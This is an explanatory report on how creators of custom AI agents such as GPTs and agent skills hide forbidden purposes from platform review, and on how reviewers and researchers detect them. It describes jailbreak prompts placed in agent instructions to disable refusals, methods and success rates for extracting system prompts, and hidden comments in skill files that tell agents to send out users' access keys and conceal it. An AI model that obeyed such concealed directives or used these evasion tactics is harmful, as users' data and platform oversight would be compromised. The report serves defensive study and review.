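# How creators of custom AI agents evade platform safeguards, and how reviewers detect it

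## What a custom agent is made of and how platforms review it

A custom agent is a language model that a third party has configured with instructions, files and tools and published for others to use. The best-known examples are GPTs, which run on OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and opened a public catalogue, the GPT Store, early in 2024. *GPTRACKER*, a 2024 study of the store by Shen, Shen and colleagues, reports that people made more than three million GPTs in the first two months. Making one takes no programming, as OpenAI noted in its launch announcement, *Introducing the GPT Store*. Agent skills, which came later, are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. People find skills through registries, sites that list them or host them for download.

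Platforms ban things such as fraud, hateful content and malware, and many check submissions against these rules. A creator is the person or organisation that configures and publishes an agent or skill. Some creators break the rules anyway, and may try to keep a forbidden agent online by putting the offending part where reviewers do not look. It therefore helps to know where each part is and who can look at it.

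### The parts of a GPT

A GPT's public listing includes a name, a short description, a category, a few suggested opening questions and a profile of the creator. The profile can show the creator's name, website and social media accounts. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* explains that verification for personal accounts can involve billing details or proof that the creator owns a domain. This verification links the listing to a payer or a domain owner, but it isn't evidence of what the agent is for.

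OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes the working parts behind a GPT's listing, field by field. In the instructions, also called the system prompt, the creator tells the model how to behave, and ChatGPT applies them to every conversation. Knowledge files are documents the model can draw on when it answers, up to 20 of them at up to 512 MB each. OpenAI recommends putting rules in the instructions and reference material in the files, but it does not require this, and a reviewer who has read only the instructions has not read everything the model may use.

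A custom agent can also have tools. Some are built in, such as web search, image generation and a sandbox for running code. Others are external APIs, which are services outside the platform that the agent can call during a conversation. OpenAI calls this feature Actions. A GPT can instead use apps, which are outside services that the user has connected, but it cannot use apps and Actions together. Actions are more interesting to a reviewer than apps because the creator chooses the server.

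Outside researchers have only ordinary accounts, but they can record the structured data behind a GPT's page, as Shen and colleagues did. This data includes information that the page doesn't display.

| Part | User | Outside researcher | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description, category, opening questions | Visible | Visible, and collectable in bulk through the store's search | Visible |
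| Creator profile | Name, plus any verified website or social accounts | The same, plus a unique creator ID | The same, plus details supplied for verification |
| Instructions | Not visible | Not visible: the field comes back empty | Full text |
| Knowledge files | Not listed, though their content can surface in answers | File IDs and file types only | Full files |
| Built-in tools | Which ones are switched on | Which ones are switched on | Full settings |
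| External APIs | That the agent has one, and sometimes a request for approval | Full settings: server, paths, descriptions, calling methods | Full settings, but not what the outside service does with the data |

OpenAI hosts the agent, so the last column lists what the company holds. Its reviewers may well read less than that.

The instructions are where a creator can most plainly tell the model what the agent is really for, but outsiders cannot read them unless the creator shares them or a user coaxes the model into repeating them. Researchers can, however, read the settings for external APIs, which ordinary users never see. Outside studies of the GPT Store therefore rely on the listing, the API settings and the agent's behavior.

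### A weather question, step by step

Shen and colleagues illustrate the machinery with a GPT that answers questions about the weather. One exchange takes five messages:

1. ChatGPT initialises the conversation with the GPT's set-up, which fixes how the model is to behave.
2. The user asks how the weather is.
3. The model interprets the question and, instead of replying, writes a call to a function of the external weather API.
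4. The weather service returns structured data, in this case a temperature of 15°C.
5. The model turns the data into an ordinary sentence, and the user reads that the temperature is 15°C.

The user sees the question, the answer, and sometimes a brief notice or a request for approval, but does not see the set-up or the raw exchange with the weather service. Each message includes its own identifier and that of the previous message, so a researcher who captures the browser traffic can reconstruct the full sequence.

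Message 3 can carry the user's words off the platform. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, creators cannot read the conversations that people have with their GPTs. But relevant parts of what the user typed may go to the external API, which the creator may run. Depending on the set-up, ChatGPT may ask the user to approve the request first. OpenAI states that it "does not audit or control" how external services use or store the data they receive.

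Message 4 contains material that was in neither the listing nor the instructions, so a reviewer who inspects only what the creator stored with OpenAI sees only part of what the user may end up reading. This matters little with an honest weather service, which receives a place name and returns a temperature.

### How an agent skill differs

A GPT runs on OpenAI's servers, while a skill usually runs on the user's own machine. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a main file called SKILL.md, which holds a short header and the instructions, plus optional helper scripts. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI can all load skills. Once installed, a skill can typically do anything the user is allowed to do on that computer, with little or no further confirmation.

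In one example, someone published a skill presented as an arithmetic calculator, but one of its scripts connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker interactive control of the user's machine. A deceptive GPT can mislead its users or pass on what they type, but it can't run programs on their computers.

A skill's risk depends on where it runs as much as on what it contains. Pluto Security points out that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's API but inherits full local privileges in Claude Code. A reviewer who tests a skill only on the API therefore hasn't seen what it could access in Claude Code. Anthropic's guide for administrators, *Skills for enterprise*, rates any bundled script as a high concern because it runs "with full environment access".

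Skills are much easier to inspect than GPTs, because anyone who downloads one can open every file in it, including the instructions. But someone still has to read the files, and some of the text may be hidden. Liu and colleagues searched for directives in HTML comments, which web pages don't display, and in invisible Unicode characters. The two large community registries they studied mainly index public code repositories, and neither vetted skills centrally, so a skill could be listed without anyone having read its files. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and by January 2026 the two registries together listed 98,380.

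### Who deceives whom

A custom agent can go wrong because of its creator, a user or an outsider. The creator may deceive the platform about what the agent does. A user may attack the agent, for instance by prompting it to reveal its instructions. An outsider may plant text in a web page or document that the agent later reads and follows as instructions, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Only the first case is evasion of review. In the other two, the creator described the agent accurately, and even a perfect reviewer would have approved it.

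The first systematic treatment of GPT security drew the lines a little differently. Tao, Cheng and colleagues, in *Opening A Pandora’s Box*, dated 31 December 2023, wrote before the GPT Store had opened, when more than 30,000 GPTs were already public. They considered whether the GPT is malicious and whether the user is, which leaves three combinations with at least one bad actor:

- **Malicious GPT, innocent user.** Their example is an assistant that corrects a tax form, alters the social security number while doing so, and secretly sends the user's details elsewhere.
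- **Innocent GPT, malicious user.** The user extracts the creator's instructions, say, or sets a trap on a website that the GPT is known to visit, so as to catch other users.
- **Malicious GPT, malicious user.** The creator offers forbidden content or malware to people who come looking for it.

The scheme has no separate category for an outsider who never uses the agent but leaves text for it to find. Deceptive creators appear both in cases where the user is a victim and in cases where the user is a willing customer. A victim may complain after noticing the harm, but a customer who got something forbidden has little reason to report it, so a platform that relies on user reports should expect fewer of them about agents that serve willing customers.

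Tao and colleagues used STRIDE, a standard checklist of six kinds of security threat, including spoofing and elevation of privilege, to identify 26 possible attack vectors. They found 19 at least partly realizable in real-world settings, where "partly" means that some step was hard to test or might have affected the live system. They considered the other seven feasible in theory but did not try them. These figures count possible attacks, by users as well as creators, on the platform as it stood at the end of 2023. They don't show how many creators carried out such attacks or how many of the attacks would still work.

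### Three forms of concealment

A *hidden intention* is a prohibited purpose that the listing does not reveal. For example, OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* forbid advertising in plugins, the format now replacing GPTs. Suppose a creator lists an agent as a houseplant adviser but built it chiefly to promote one brand of fertiliser. The description might be entirely true, since the agent does give advice on houseplants, but it omits the agent's main purpose.

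A *hidden instruction* is a directive that the model reads but a user or human reviewer does not see. For example, the main file of a skill for tidying up recipes might contain a comment, absent from the displayed page, that tells the model to give all quantities in grams. The instruction is harmless, but a reviewer who read only the displayed page would approve the skill without seeing it. By this definition, all of a GPT's instructions are hidden from its users, but that is how the product works and is not a sign of bad faith. Concealment becomes a problem for review when the reviewer does not see the directive either, or when the directive contradicts the listing.

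*Off-platform redirection* means leading a user from the reviewed platform to an outside site, directly or through an intermediate address. A cooking agent that ends its answers with a shortened link to the creator's recipe blog is one example. Outside links are normal, and in its current rules OpenAI tells developers who sell physical goods through a plugin to take payment on their own domain. The reviewer has to check where the link ends up and whether the listing gave the user any reason to expect that.

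Shen and colleagues found creators of rule-breaking GPTs using concealed purposes and redirection, and they name external APIs as another way to get past OpenAI's review. An API lets a creator keep content on a server that the platform does not run, though it is not in itself a disguise.

### OpenAI's review of GPTs

When OpenAI opened the store, it announced a review process that combined human and automated review. It also takes reports from users. Today a GPT may go through an automatic check against sharing and policy requirements before its creator can share it widely. Each public Action in a GPT needs a valid link to a privacy policy. A creator whose GPT fails the check can change it and try again, keep it private or, where OpenAI offers the option, appeal. The creator cannot edit or share the GPT during an appeal.

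A creator can still edit a GPT after it is approved. The edits stay in a draft until the creator selects "Update", which applies them to the live version. OpenAI does not describe any new human approval before the edits go live, so a reviewer's decision is best read as applying only to the version reviewed.

Organisations can add their own restrictions to the platform's. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, administrators can let members use all third-party GPTs, only those that an owner has approved, or none. They can also restrict Actions to a list of permitted domains, but only for GPTs created inside the workspace, not for third-party GPTs from the public store.

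OpenAI plans to retire GPTs and is helping creators move them to plugins. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs, and creation ended in affected Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. Standard retirement is set for 11 December 2026. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027, as do those with an approved deferral. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the transition affects every plan, but the detailed dates are for Enterprise and may differ for other plans. A public GPT built in an affected workspace follows that workspace's timetable, even for users outside it.

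### From GPTs to plugins

Research on GPTs therefore concerns a format near its end, but the parts of a GPT have successors. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* says a plugin can contain skills, which carry instructions, and apps, which connect ChatGPT to outside services. Creators may be able to carry over a GPT's published instructions and knowledge. The closest equivalent to Actions is an app that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for models to call tools on a separately run server. The plugin directory is open across ChatGPT plans, while personal skills outside a plugin are generally available only on the Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans.

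OpenAI describes a considerably more demanding review for plugins than for GPTs. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer first verifies a personal or corporate identity and uploads the package. Automated checks then examine the metadata and any skills, and the required skill scans must finish successfully before the developer can submit. If the plugin connects to an MCP server, the developer must also prove control of the domain, and OpenAI scans the server's tools.

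The package then goes to a review team. For a plugin with an MCP connection, the developer supplies a video walkthrough, five cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a test account if sign-in is needed. The team can then run the plugin as well as check its text. But the developer wrote the cases, and passing them shows only that the plugin does what it promises in those eight. Reviewers have to test other cases to find out whether it does anything else.

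Review now continues after publication. Changes to a plugin's metadata or skills require a new upload, which gets its own checks and review outcome. OpenAI also scans the connected server every day. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the previously approved definition while the developer fixes the problem or appeals. These scans mainly check how the server describes its tools, rather than what it does with users' data after receiving it.

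OpenAI's written rules require descriptions to match a tool's actual behaviour, bar metadata that conceals behaviour, and forbid attempts to redirect the interaction. Encoding or obfuscating an instruction does not exempt it from these rules. Developers must also expose each operation separately, so that a generic tool cannot give access to functions that nobody submitted for review. The "OpenAI Verified" badge marks plugins that come from selected developers and that OpenAI has reviewed for quality, reliability and usefulness, but OpenAI warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own security review.

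### Scanning at ClawHub and Anthropic

ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw, relies heavily on automated scanning. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* reports that OpenClaw sends each complete package to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which reviews what the code does and compares the package with known malware. The maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet".

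ClawHub also publishes audits by its own scanner, ClawScan, which disclose more than whether a skill passed. ClawHub's *OpenAI Developer Docs* (2026) covers a skill that looks up OpenAI's documentation. The skill passed on 1 May 2026, although the audit noted that its metadata left out some details of how it runs. According to the page, ClawScan performs a static check, meaning that it inspects a skill's text, code or settings without running them. In a dynamic test, someone runs or questions the agent and records what it does. A static check of a skill's own files cannot inspect code that the skill downloads when it is used. ClawHub's *Claude Code Security Scan* covers such a skill, which was coherent for its stated purpose but worked by fetching and running an unvetted outside software package.

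Anthropic scans third-party skills and plugins to protect the organisation that installs them, but only on Enterprise plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan runs when a member uploads or edits a skill or plugin, and usually takes a minute or two. It has been on by default for Enterprise organisations that had not chosen a setting before 2 October 2026. A skill or plugin that passes installs normally, one that gets a warning stays usable but shows a caution notice, and one that fails is blocked unless someone with the right permission allows that version.

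Anthropic does not scan add-ons that were in the organisation before the setting was turned on, skills that members create with Claude, MCP servers, or skills shared through MCP servers. It scans nothing for organisations with certain data-handling arrangements, such as zero data retention. Anthropic also warns that a pass means only that the scan did not find the kind of threat it looks for.

For that reason the company asks administrators to keep reviewing skills by hand. The checklist in *Skills for enterprise* includes reading every file, running the scripts in a sandbox and comparing the results with the description, looking for instructions that hide actions from the user, and confirming where each outside address leads. *Skills for enterprise* also calls for a reviewer other than the author. Anthropic does not scan skills uploaded through its API. For these, it tells administrators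 to rely on the checklist and pin each deployment to a specific version.

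## Screening the public listing for a concealed purpose

A reviewer usually starts with the listing because it is the easiest part of an agent to check. It is short, public, and readable without running the agent, so outside researchers can study this step more easily than most later ones. Their work suggests that checking listings catches many creators who are open about what their agent does, but provides little evidence when the description is innocent.

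The largest study of this kind is GPTRACKER, which Shen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. Before that, Su and colleagues had reviewed 1,000 GPTs by hand and found eight that broke the rules. The whole store was too large to review by hand, so Shen and colleagues used a language model for the first review.

### How GPTRACKER collected and screened listings

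The store's homepage showed only about 200 featured or trending GPTs. To reach the rest, the researchers searched for each of the 10,000 most common English words and saved the data for every result. They repeated this every two weeks from March to October 2024. When a known GPT dropped out of the results, they opened its page to see whether it was still there. The collection grew from 511,479 GPTs in the first round to 755,297 in the sixteenth. It probably under-represents GPTs with listings in other languages, since every search word was English.

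From OpenAI's rules the researchers drew up 11 forbidden scenarios, such as malware, fraud and hate speech. They left out legal, financial and health advice because OpenAI's rules on those had become unclear. They call a GPT "misused" if it falls under any of the 11. The screen has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives a table of the policies along with a GPT's name, description and opening questions. It lists the policies that the GPT appears to violate and gives each a risk score from 0 to 1.
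2. The model does this three times, and the researchers average the scores for each policy. Scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8 for fraud, for example, average 0.73.
3. A GPT that reaches the cut-off of 0.70 on any policy goes to human review.
4. Two of the researchers read the listing and compare it with the policy. The GPT counts as misused only if both say it is.

The model flagged 3,166 GPTs, and the two readers confirmed 2,051 of them, or about 65%. These came from 1,634 creators and fell under ten of the eleven scenarios. The researchers found none in the eleventh, child sexual abuse material. Illegal activity was the most common scenario (710 GPTs), followed by fraud (544) and economic harm (338). These labels are broad, since fraud includes academic cheating and economic harm includes gambling.

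This screening is designed to find only GPTs whose listings reveal their purpose. The most heavily used of these, with 300,000 interactions, offered to rewrite machine-generated text so that AI detectors would not recognise it, and ranked 18th worldwide in the store's Writing category. Even with this limit, the screening had many GPTs to find, because OpenAI's own review had left them in the store.

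### Choosing the cut-off

To set the cut-off, Shen and colleagues divided the scores from 0.50 to 1.00 into bands of 0.05 and drew 50 random listings from each band except the top one, which had only nine. Two of the researchers labelled all 459 listings by hand, agreed on 81.70%, and settled the rest by discussion.

They then compared cut-offs by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged listings that are truly misused, and recall is the share of truly misused listings that the screen flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table shows five of the ten cut-offs they tried. The two columns of counts are calculated from the published rates and the sample sizes.

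| Cut-off | Listings flagged | Truly misused among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 459 | 231 | 0.503 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| 0.60 | 359 | 217 | 0.604 | 0.939 | 0.736 |
| 0.70 | 259 | 192 | 0.741 | 0.831 | 0.784 |
| 0.80 | 159 | 123 | 0.774 | 0.532 | 0.631 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 48 | 0.814 | 0.208 | 0.331 |

A cut-off of 0.70 gave the best F1 score and accuracy. Raising it to 0.90 would have given the human readers 56 fewer false alarms but missed 144 more misused listings. Precision would have improved only from 0.741 to 0.814, so nearly one flag in five would still have been wrong. A platform that removed GPTs on the score alone would take down many innocent ones even with a very strict cut-off.

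F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not be right when people check every flag. A false alarm takes someone a minute or two to read, but nobody looks again at a listing that the screen has passed, so there is a case for a lower threshold. At 0.65, recall on the same test set rises to 0.909 and precision falls to 0.680, which works out to 18 more misused listings caught and 32 more false alarms. When the researchers searched the unflagged listings for the word "jailbreak", a term for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, they found four misused GPTs, three of which had scored 0.69 and one 0.50. They note that users of the screen can lower the threshold if they want higher recall.

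### Why simpler methods failed

Shen and colleagues tried two cheaper approaches. One was topic modelling, which groups texts by theme without predefined themes. It sorted the GPTs into 5,544 topics but left about 249,000 of them, roughly a third of the store, without a topic. After reviewing the results, the researchers abandoned the method because it could not handle the slang, the many languages or the intentions behind the listings.

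Text similarity measures how close a listing is in meaning to the description of a forbidden scenario, but tools with opposite purposes can be described in nearly the same words. A tool to "detect AI-generated fake news" has a description close to that of a tool that generates fake news, though only the second breaks the rules. Some names also require outside knowledge to interpret. For example, a method that compares words can't link "kuda77" to gambling without information that it is an Indonesian gambling site.

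The researchers tested two similarity models on a set of listings, half of them misused, and reported each model at its best setting. Both had a recall of 1.000 or very near it and a precision of about 0.500, which means they flagged practically every listing. The test was hard because the language model had already flagged every listing in the set as suspicious. On a random sample, text similarity could presumably distinguish a recipe assistant from a malware generator, but reviewers need help mostly with listings that merely sound alike.

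The wording of the request to the language model also affected the results. Asking for a "risk score" gave an F1 of 0.784, while asking for a "confidence score" gave 0.735. The researchers chose the wording and the cut-off using the same 459 listings on which they report the results, so the published figures may be slightly too high.

### False alarms and disputed cases

The researchers examined 120 randomly chosen false alarms, meaning GPTs that the model had flagged and the human readers had not judged to be misused:

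- In 63 cases the listing showed no apparent misuse. One was simply called "Code Generator".
- In 26 cases the GPT was meant to prevent misuse, for example by detecting scams.
- In 22 cases it offered a game, a fictional world or a character to talk to.
- In 9 cases the listing was too thin to judge, such as one titled "CS Help".

The language model made some of the same mistakes as text similarity, though far less often. Listings for a scam detector or a murder mystery have to mention scams or murder, and reviewers can spot these mistakes quickly. "CS Help" is harder to judge because a reviewer who reads the listing has only the same few words the model was given.

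The human readers also disagreed with each other on about one in seven of the flagged cases. The researchers reviewed 120 of these disagreements as well. Forty involved GPTs that had an acceptable stated purpose but could easily be used for a bad one, such as a cybersecurity assistant that suggested "generate malware" as an opening question. In 38, the GPT had an alarming name, such as "Poison Maker", but its opening questions were not alarming. Another 37 involved GPTs named after real or fictional criminals, such as the serial killer Ted Bundy, and the readers could not agree whether these were entertainment. The last five involved GPTs that invited users to try to break them.

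Shen and colleagues excluded every GPT that the readers disagreed on, so 2,051 is a conservative count of what the listings reveal. The exclusion also partly explains why the readers confirmed only 65% of the flagged GPTs, when precision on the test set was 74%. For the test set, the readers had discussed each disagreement and chosen a label instead of excluding the GPT.

Alarming words in a listing do not reliably predict what an agent does. Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, collected GPTs by keyword and asked each one questions that invited a violation. Of the GPTs found with words such as "girlfriend", 98.0% broke the rule against romantic companionship. Of those found with words such as "hacker" and "coding", only 7.4% broke the privacy rule they were tested on. A listing that advertises a virtual girlfriend more or less describes the violation, whereas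 one that contains "hacker" may be for a network administrators' course.

### How many misused GPTs the screen may have missed

The recall of 0.831 covers only listings that scored at least 0.50, because the test set contained no others. This is also why the recall at 0.50 is 1.000. A misused GPT that scored 0.30 would have been left out of the test set and not counted as a miss, so the result doesn't show that the screen caught 83% of the misused GPTs in the store.

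The figure is doubtful even for listings above 0.50. The researchers sampled the same number of listings from nearly every band, regardless of how many the store had in it. In the band just below the cut-off, from 0.65 to 0.70, 18 of the 50 sampled listings were misused. The real store probably had many more listings in that band than in the higher ones, given that the top band could supply only nine, but Shen and colleagues do not report the band sizes. If so, the screen missed more than the test set suggests.

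They checked for misses directly by taking 120 random listings that the screen had passed, and found no misuse in any of them. This is reassuring, but 120 is a small sample for a store of this size. If 2.5% of the passed listings were misused, the chance of finding no misuse in 120 random ones would be 0.975^120, or about 5%. By the usual standard in statistics, the sample therefore rules out rates above roughly 2.5%, but not lower ones.

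The screen passed about 752,000 listings, and 2.5% of that is about 18,800, or nine times the 2,051 misused GPTs that the study found. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be far smaller. But to show with the same confidence that the screen had missed no more than 2,051, the researchers would have needed to check about 1,100 random listings and find no misuse.

Even the limit of 18,800 probably covers only part of the problem. In the rest of the study, the readers judged GPTs by their names, descriptions and opening questions. If they did the same with the 120, they could have found listings that the model had misread, but not GPTs whose listings were misleading.

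### Why a bland listing gets through

Suppose a creator publishes a GPT as a study planner, with a description and four opening questions that are all harmless, but writes instructions that make it an essay-writing service. The language model gives the listing a low risk score, which is correct for the text alone, and two careful people would also pass it. A better model or a lower cut-off would not help, because the listing contains no evidence of the hidden purpose.

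Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) showed in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* that a GPT in the public store can have a harmless listing and still contain a forbidden file. They published a GPT listed as a simple task manager and put in its knowledge files a list of phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. A user who knew what to ask for could retrieve the addresses. They deleted the GPT as soon as the experiment ended. Because they published only one GPT, the experiment doesn't show how often OpenAI would have caught this kind of concealment.

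Creators can also learn from being caught. Shen and colleagues describe one who put the word "JAILBROKEN" in a GPT's title. After the GPT disappeared from the store, the creator published a new one under the same title without that word.

A bland listing makes a forbidden service harder for willing customers to find, because the store's search matches words. The tool for evading AI detectors could hardly have attracted 300,000 interactions under the name "Writing Helper". Creators who serve such customers therefore have a reason to be fairly open, unless they can advertise the GPT somewhere else. Creators who want to deceive users have a reason to hide the GPT's purpose, since their victims must believe that they are getting an ordinary assistant. So a listing screen is probably weakest against the GPTs that do their own users the most harm.

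Shen and colleagues looked for disguised GPTs separately by scanning the web domains that creators had linked. They acknowledge that a GPT with neither a revealing description nor a linked domain would escape both methods.

### Weak signals around the text

A few details of a listing, such as its category, may still be informative when the wording is not. Of the misused GPTs, 49.10% were in the category "Other" or had no category, compared with 41.61% of normal GPTs. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that creators of misused GPTs tend not to disclose what the GPTs are for.

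The category "Other" accounted for 32.23% of misused GPTs and 19.30% of normal ones, but a missing category was less common among misused GPTs, at 16.87% against 22.31%. Only the choice of "Other" therefore points towards misuse, and only weakly. By the study's counts, a reviewer who opened every GPT in "Other" would find about one known misused GPT in 210, compared with one in 350 across the store. Reviewers could use the category to decide which listings to read first, but not as a reason to reject one.

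Another signal is a large number of near-identical agents from one creator. Most offenders don't show this signal, because 1,509 of the 1,634 creators made only one misused GPT. Many of the other 125 published a batch in a short time for a single purpose. One creator made 97 GPTs in four hours, all to get past AI detectors. Another published 21 under different names, aimed at German speakers and at people interested in quantum computing, AI or cryptocurrency, all promoting the same trading platform.

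Each of those 21 listings might pass if a reviewer saw it alone, but the repetition is hard to miss when they are side by side. It therefore makes sense for a platform to review a creator's listings together. An honest business may also publish a batch, such as one assistant for each of its products, so the reviewer has to ask why a creator has listed the same service under so many names.

A verified social media account on a creator's profile offers little reassurance. Creators of misused GPTs were somewhat more likely than other creators to have linked a LinkedIn account (7.77% against 5.45%) or a GitHub account (6.18% against 2.68%). The researchers suggest that a linked account can make a GPT look more credible, which would appeal to both honest and dishonest creators.

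All these comparisons cover only the misused GPTs that the listing screen found, which mostly did not hide their purpose. Nobody knows whether well-disguised GPTs also favour "Other". A careful creator might well choose a specific category, since that would fit the disguise better.

Some listings have almost no text to screen. In the data that Hou and colleagues gathered on six stores, about 5% of GPTs had no description. On Coze, a store run by ByteDance, 62% of agents had none. Rodriguez and colleagues excluded 19 of the 821 GPTs they collected because they could not write suitable test questions without a description. A missing description is not evidence of bad intent, but it leaves reviewers without a claim to compare with the rest of the agent. Platforms could require creators to write one.

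### Comparing the description with the instructions

The obvious way to check a public listing is to compare it with the creator's instructions. Hou and colleagues did this using both texts from 42,892 agents: 24,796 from FlowGPT, 12,234 from the GPT Store and 5,862 from Poe. FlowGPT and Poe let creators make their instructions public, but for the GPT Store the researchers had to extract them from the GPTs themselves, which was slow.

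A small language model, Llama 3 8B, compared each agent's description with its instructions and scored their consistency from 0 to 1, giving a reason for each score. A score of 0 meant that the two described completely different tasks, and 1 meant that the instructions precisely extended the description. The researchers counted scores below 0.6 as inconsistent, and 35.31% of the agents scored that low. The share was 30.40% on the GPT Store, 33.59% on FlowGPT and 52.85% on Poe.

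Some listings were plainly deceptive. One FlowGPT agent's description called it "the most secure AI source", while its instructions contained complete code for viruses and other malware. Another agent's description gave almost no information, and its instructions directed the model to accept dangerous requests, including requests for ransomware.

Hou and colleagues attribute relatively few of the low scores to malicious intent, so the scores do not show that a third of creators are hiding something. Frequent reasons for a low score were mismatched details (2,098 agents) and missing information (1,440). A description is a line or two of advertising, while instructions can run to pages, so some difference is normal. Many creators also write careless descriptions, or change the instructions later and forget to update the listing. The researchers report no test of the scoring model against human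 judgement, so it is unclear how many of the low scores a person would agree with.

They argue that the mismatches matter because 57.38% of the inconsistent agents contained harmful content, but that figure depends heavily on the store. More than half of the inconsistent agents came from FlowGPT, where their detectors marked 54.28% of the agents they examined as malicious, compared with only 3.19% on the GPT Store. That 3.19% amounts to roughly 730 GPTs, while about 3,700 GPTs had inconsistent descriptions. Even if all 730 were also inconsistent, the detectors would have flagged only about one in five of the inconsistent GPTs. A mismatch on the GPT Store is therefore a reason to read the agent's instructions, but most of the time the description will just be sloppy.

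The sample probably also misses the most careful offenders. On FlowGPT and Poe, it includes only creators who chose to publish their instructions, and someone hiding a forbidden purpose has good reason not to. On the GPT Store, it includes only GPTs whose instructions could be extracted by prompting. A platform already has every agent's instructions and can compare them with the public listing whenever a creator changes either one. The comparison would still have to include the knowledge files, where Hou and colleagues put the phishing addresses in their own test.

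## Examining the instructions for hidden text and directives

Comparing a description with the instructions works only if the reviewer sees the same text the model receives, and reviewers often don't. Outside researchers usually have no copy of a GPT's instructions, and someone who opens a skill in a browser may see less of its text than the agent receives. A reviewer with the complete text still has to work out which of its many instructions are harmful.

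Examining the instructions is worthwhile because creators put much of the harm there rather than in code. In the study of 98,380 skills by Liu and colleagues, 84.2% of the labelled vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, of which VirusTotal classed 6,637 as malicious. About 62% of these contained no malicious code, because their creators had used ordinary language to tell the agent what to do.

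### Four things called hidden instructions

The phrase "hidden instructions" covers four different things, and the first of them is entirely normal.

| Kind | Who does not see it | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that only the platform can read | Users and outside researchers | An empty field in the data behind the agent's page |
| Instructions meant to switch off the model's refusals | Users and outside researchers, unless the creator publishes them | Talk of breaking rules or policies, often with a character for the model to play |
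| Text that the model reads but a human reader does not see | Anyone who reads only the displayed page | Comments, long runs of blank lines or non-displaying characters in the raw file |
| Directives to conceal an action from the user | The agent's user, who sees only the answers | Wording about what the agent should leave out of its answers |

A passage can be both hidden and disguised as harmless. VirusTotal found four skills, all named "api-helper", with a comment that told the agent to send the user's access keys to an outside address and to avoid mentioning that address. A reviewer can see the comment by opening the raw file, but still has to recognize that the instruction is harmful, because the creator described it as a routine security practice.

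### Instructions that switch off refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for things such as malware. If a creator puts a jailbreak prompt in an agent's instructions, it applies to every conversation, so users don't need to know how to write one.

The main public evidence on such agents is now a few years old. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) identified 198 of them on the platforms Poe and FlowGPT, dating from February to September 2023. The researchers searched with 73 terms taken from underground advertisements for criminal AI services and found 749 agents. A text classifier flagged 571 of these as suspicious. The researchers then asked each flagged agent for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites, making each request three times, and counted the 198 that gave a usable answer at least once. Of these, 184 produced malicious code, 80 wrote phishing emails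 and 31 built phishing pages.

All but two of the 198 agents ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, mostly GPT-3.5. The jailbreak prompt was public for 143 of them, so the platforms could have found nearly three quarters of the agents by reading their public prompts. The researchers reported their findings to both platforms in autumn 2023. By March 2024, 87 of the 125 agents on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

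The other 55 agents had concealed prompts. Lin and colleagues got the models to repeat them and recovered 52 different prompts from 54 agents. These results don't show how many creators conceal a jailbreak behind a harmless listing, because the search began with agents whose public text already looked suspicious. They also come from 2023 models, and newer models may respond differently to the same prompts.

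Words about rules, policies, ethics and fictional characters recurred in both the visible and the concealed prompts, and the researchers found both kinds similar in meaning to publicly shared jailbreak prompts. A platform could therefore compare new instructions with public collections of known jailbreaks, but this would also flag some innocent agents, such as one that teaches security staff to recognize jailbreaks.

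There is much less evidence about the GPT Store, where Shen and colleagues examined only one case of a prompt for disabling refusals. That case shows that a creator tried this, but not how common the practice was.

### Why researchers extract what the platform already holds

Shen and colleagues left GPTs' instructions out of their large-scale analysis because outsiders normally cannot see them. To read a GPT's instructions, a researcher has to get the GPT to repeat them.

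A custom GPT's instructions are usually easy to extract. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested 10,000 GPTs across different categories and levels of use. They tried more elaborate requests when simpler ones failed, and obtained the instructions of 98.8% of the GPTs. They reconstructed the instructions of about half of the remaining 120 through longer conversations.

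Some creators had told their GPTs to keep the instructions secret, but 77.5% of these GPTs still revealed them in response to basic requests. Simply stating that the instructions were confidential gave little protection. Longer defences worked better, especially those that included examples of requests to refuse and the exact reply to give.

Wei and Xue treat prompt extraction mainly as a threat to honest creators, whose work others can copy. It is also useful for research on dishonest creators, who can't count on keeping their instructions secret from a determined investigator. But the extracted text is not always an exact copy, because the model may paraphrase. Lin and colleagues tested their extraction method on the 143 agents whose prompts they could already see. It succeeded 93.01% of the time, and the recovered prompts scored 0.88 for closeness of wording and 0.83 for closeness of meaning,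 where 1 is a perfect match. That is accurate enough to learn what an agent is for, but probably not to find invisible characters, since the model generates the text anew.

A platform doesn't face these difficulties, and it can also search its whole store for copied instructions. Wei and Xue found 119 pairs of GPTs with a similarity score above 0.95 out of 1, including two pairs in which different creators had used identical instructions. They were looking for copyright infringement, but a platform could use the same comparison to detect when someone has republished a banned agent from a new account.

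### Reading the raw file

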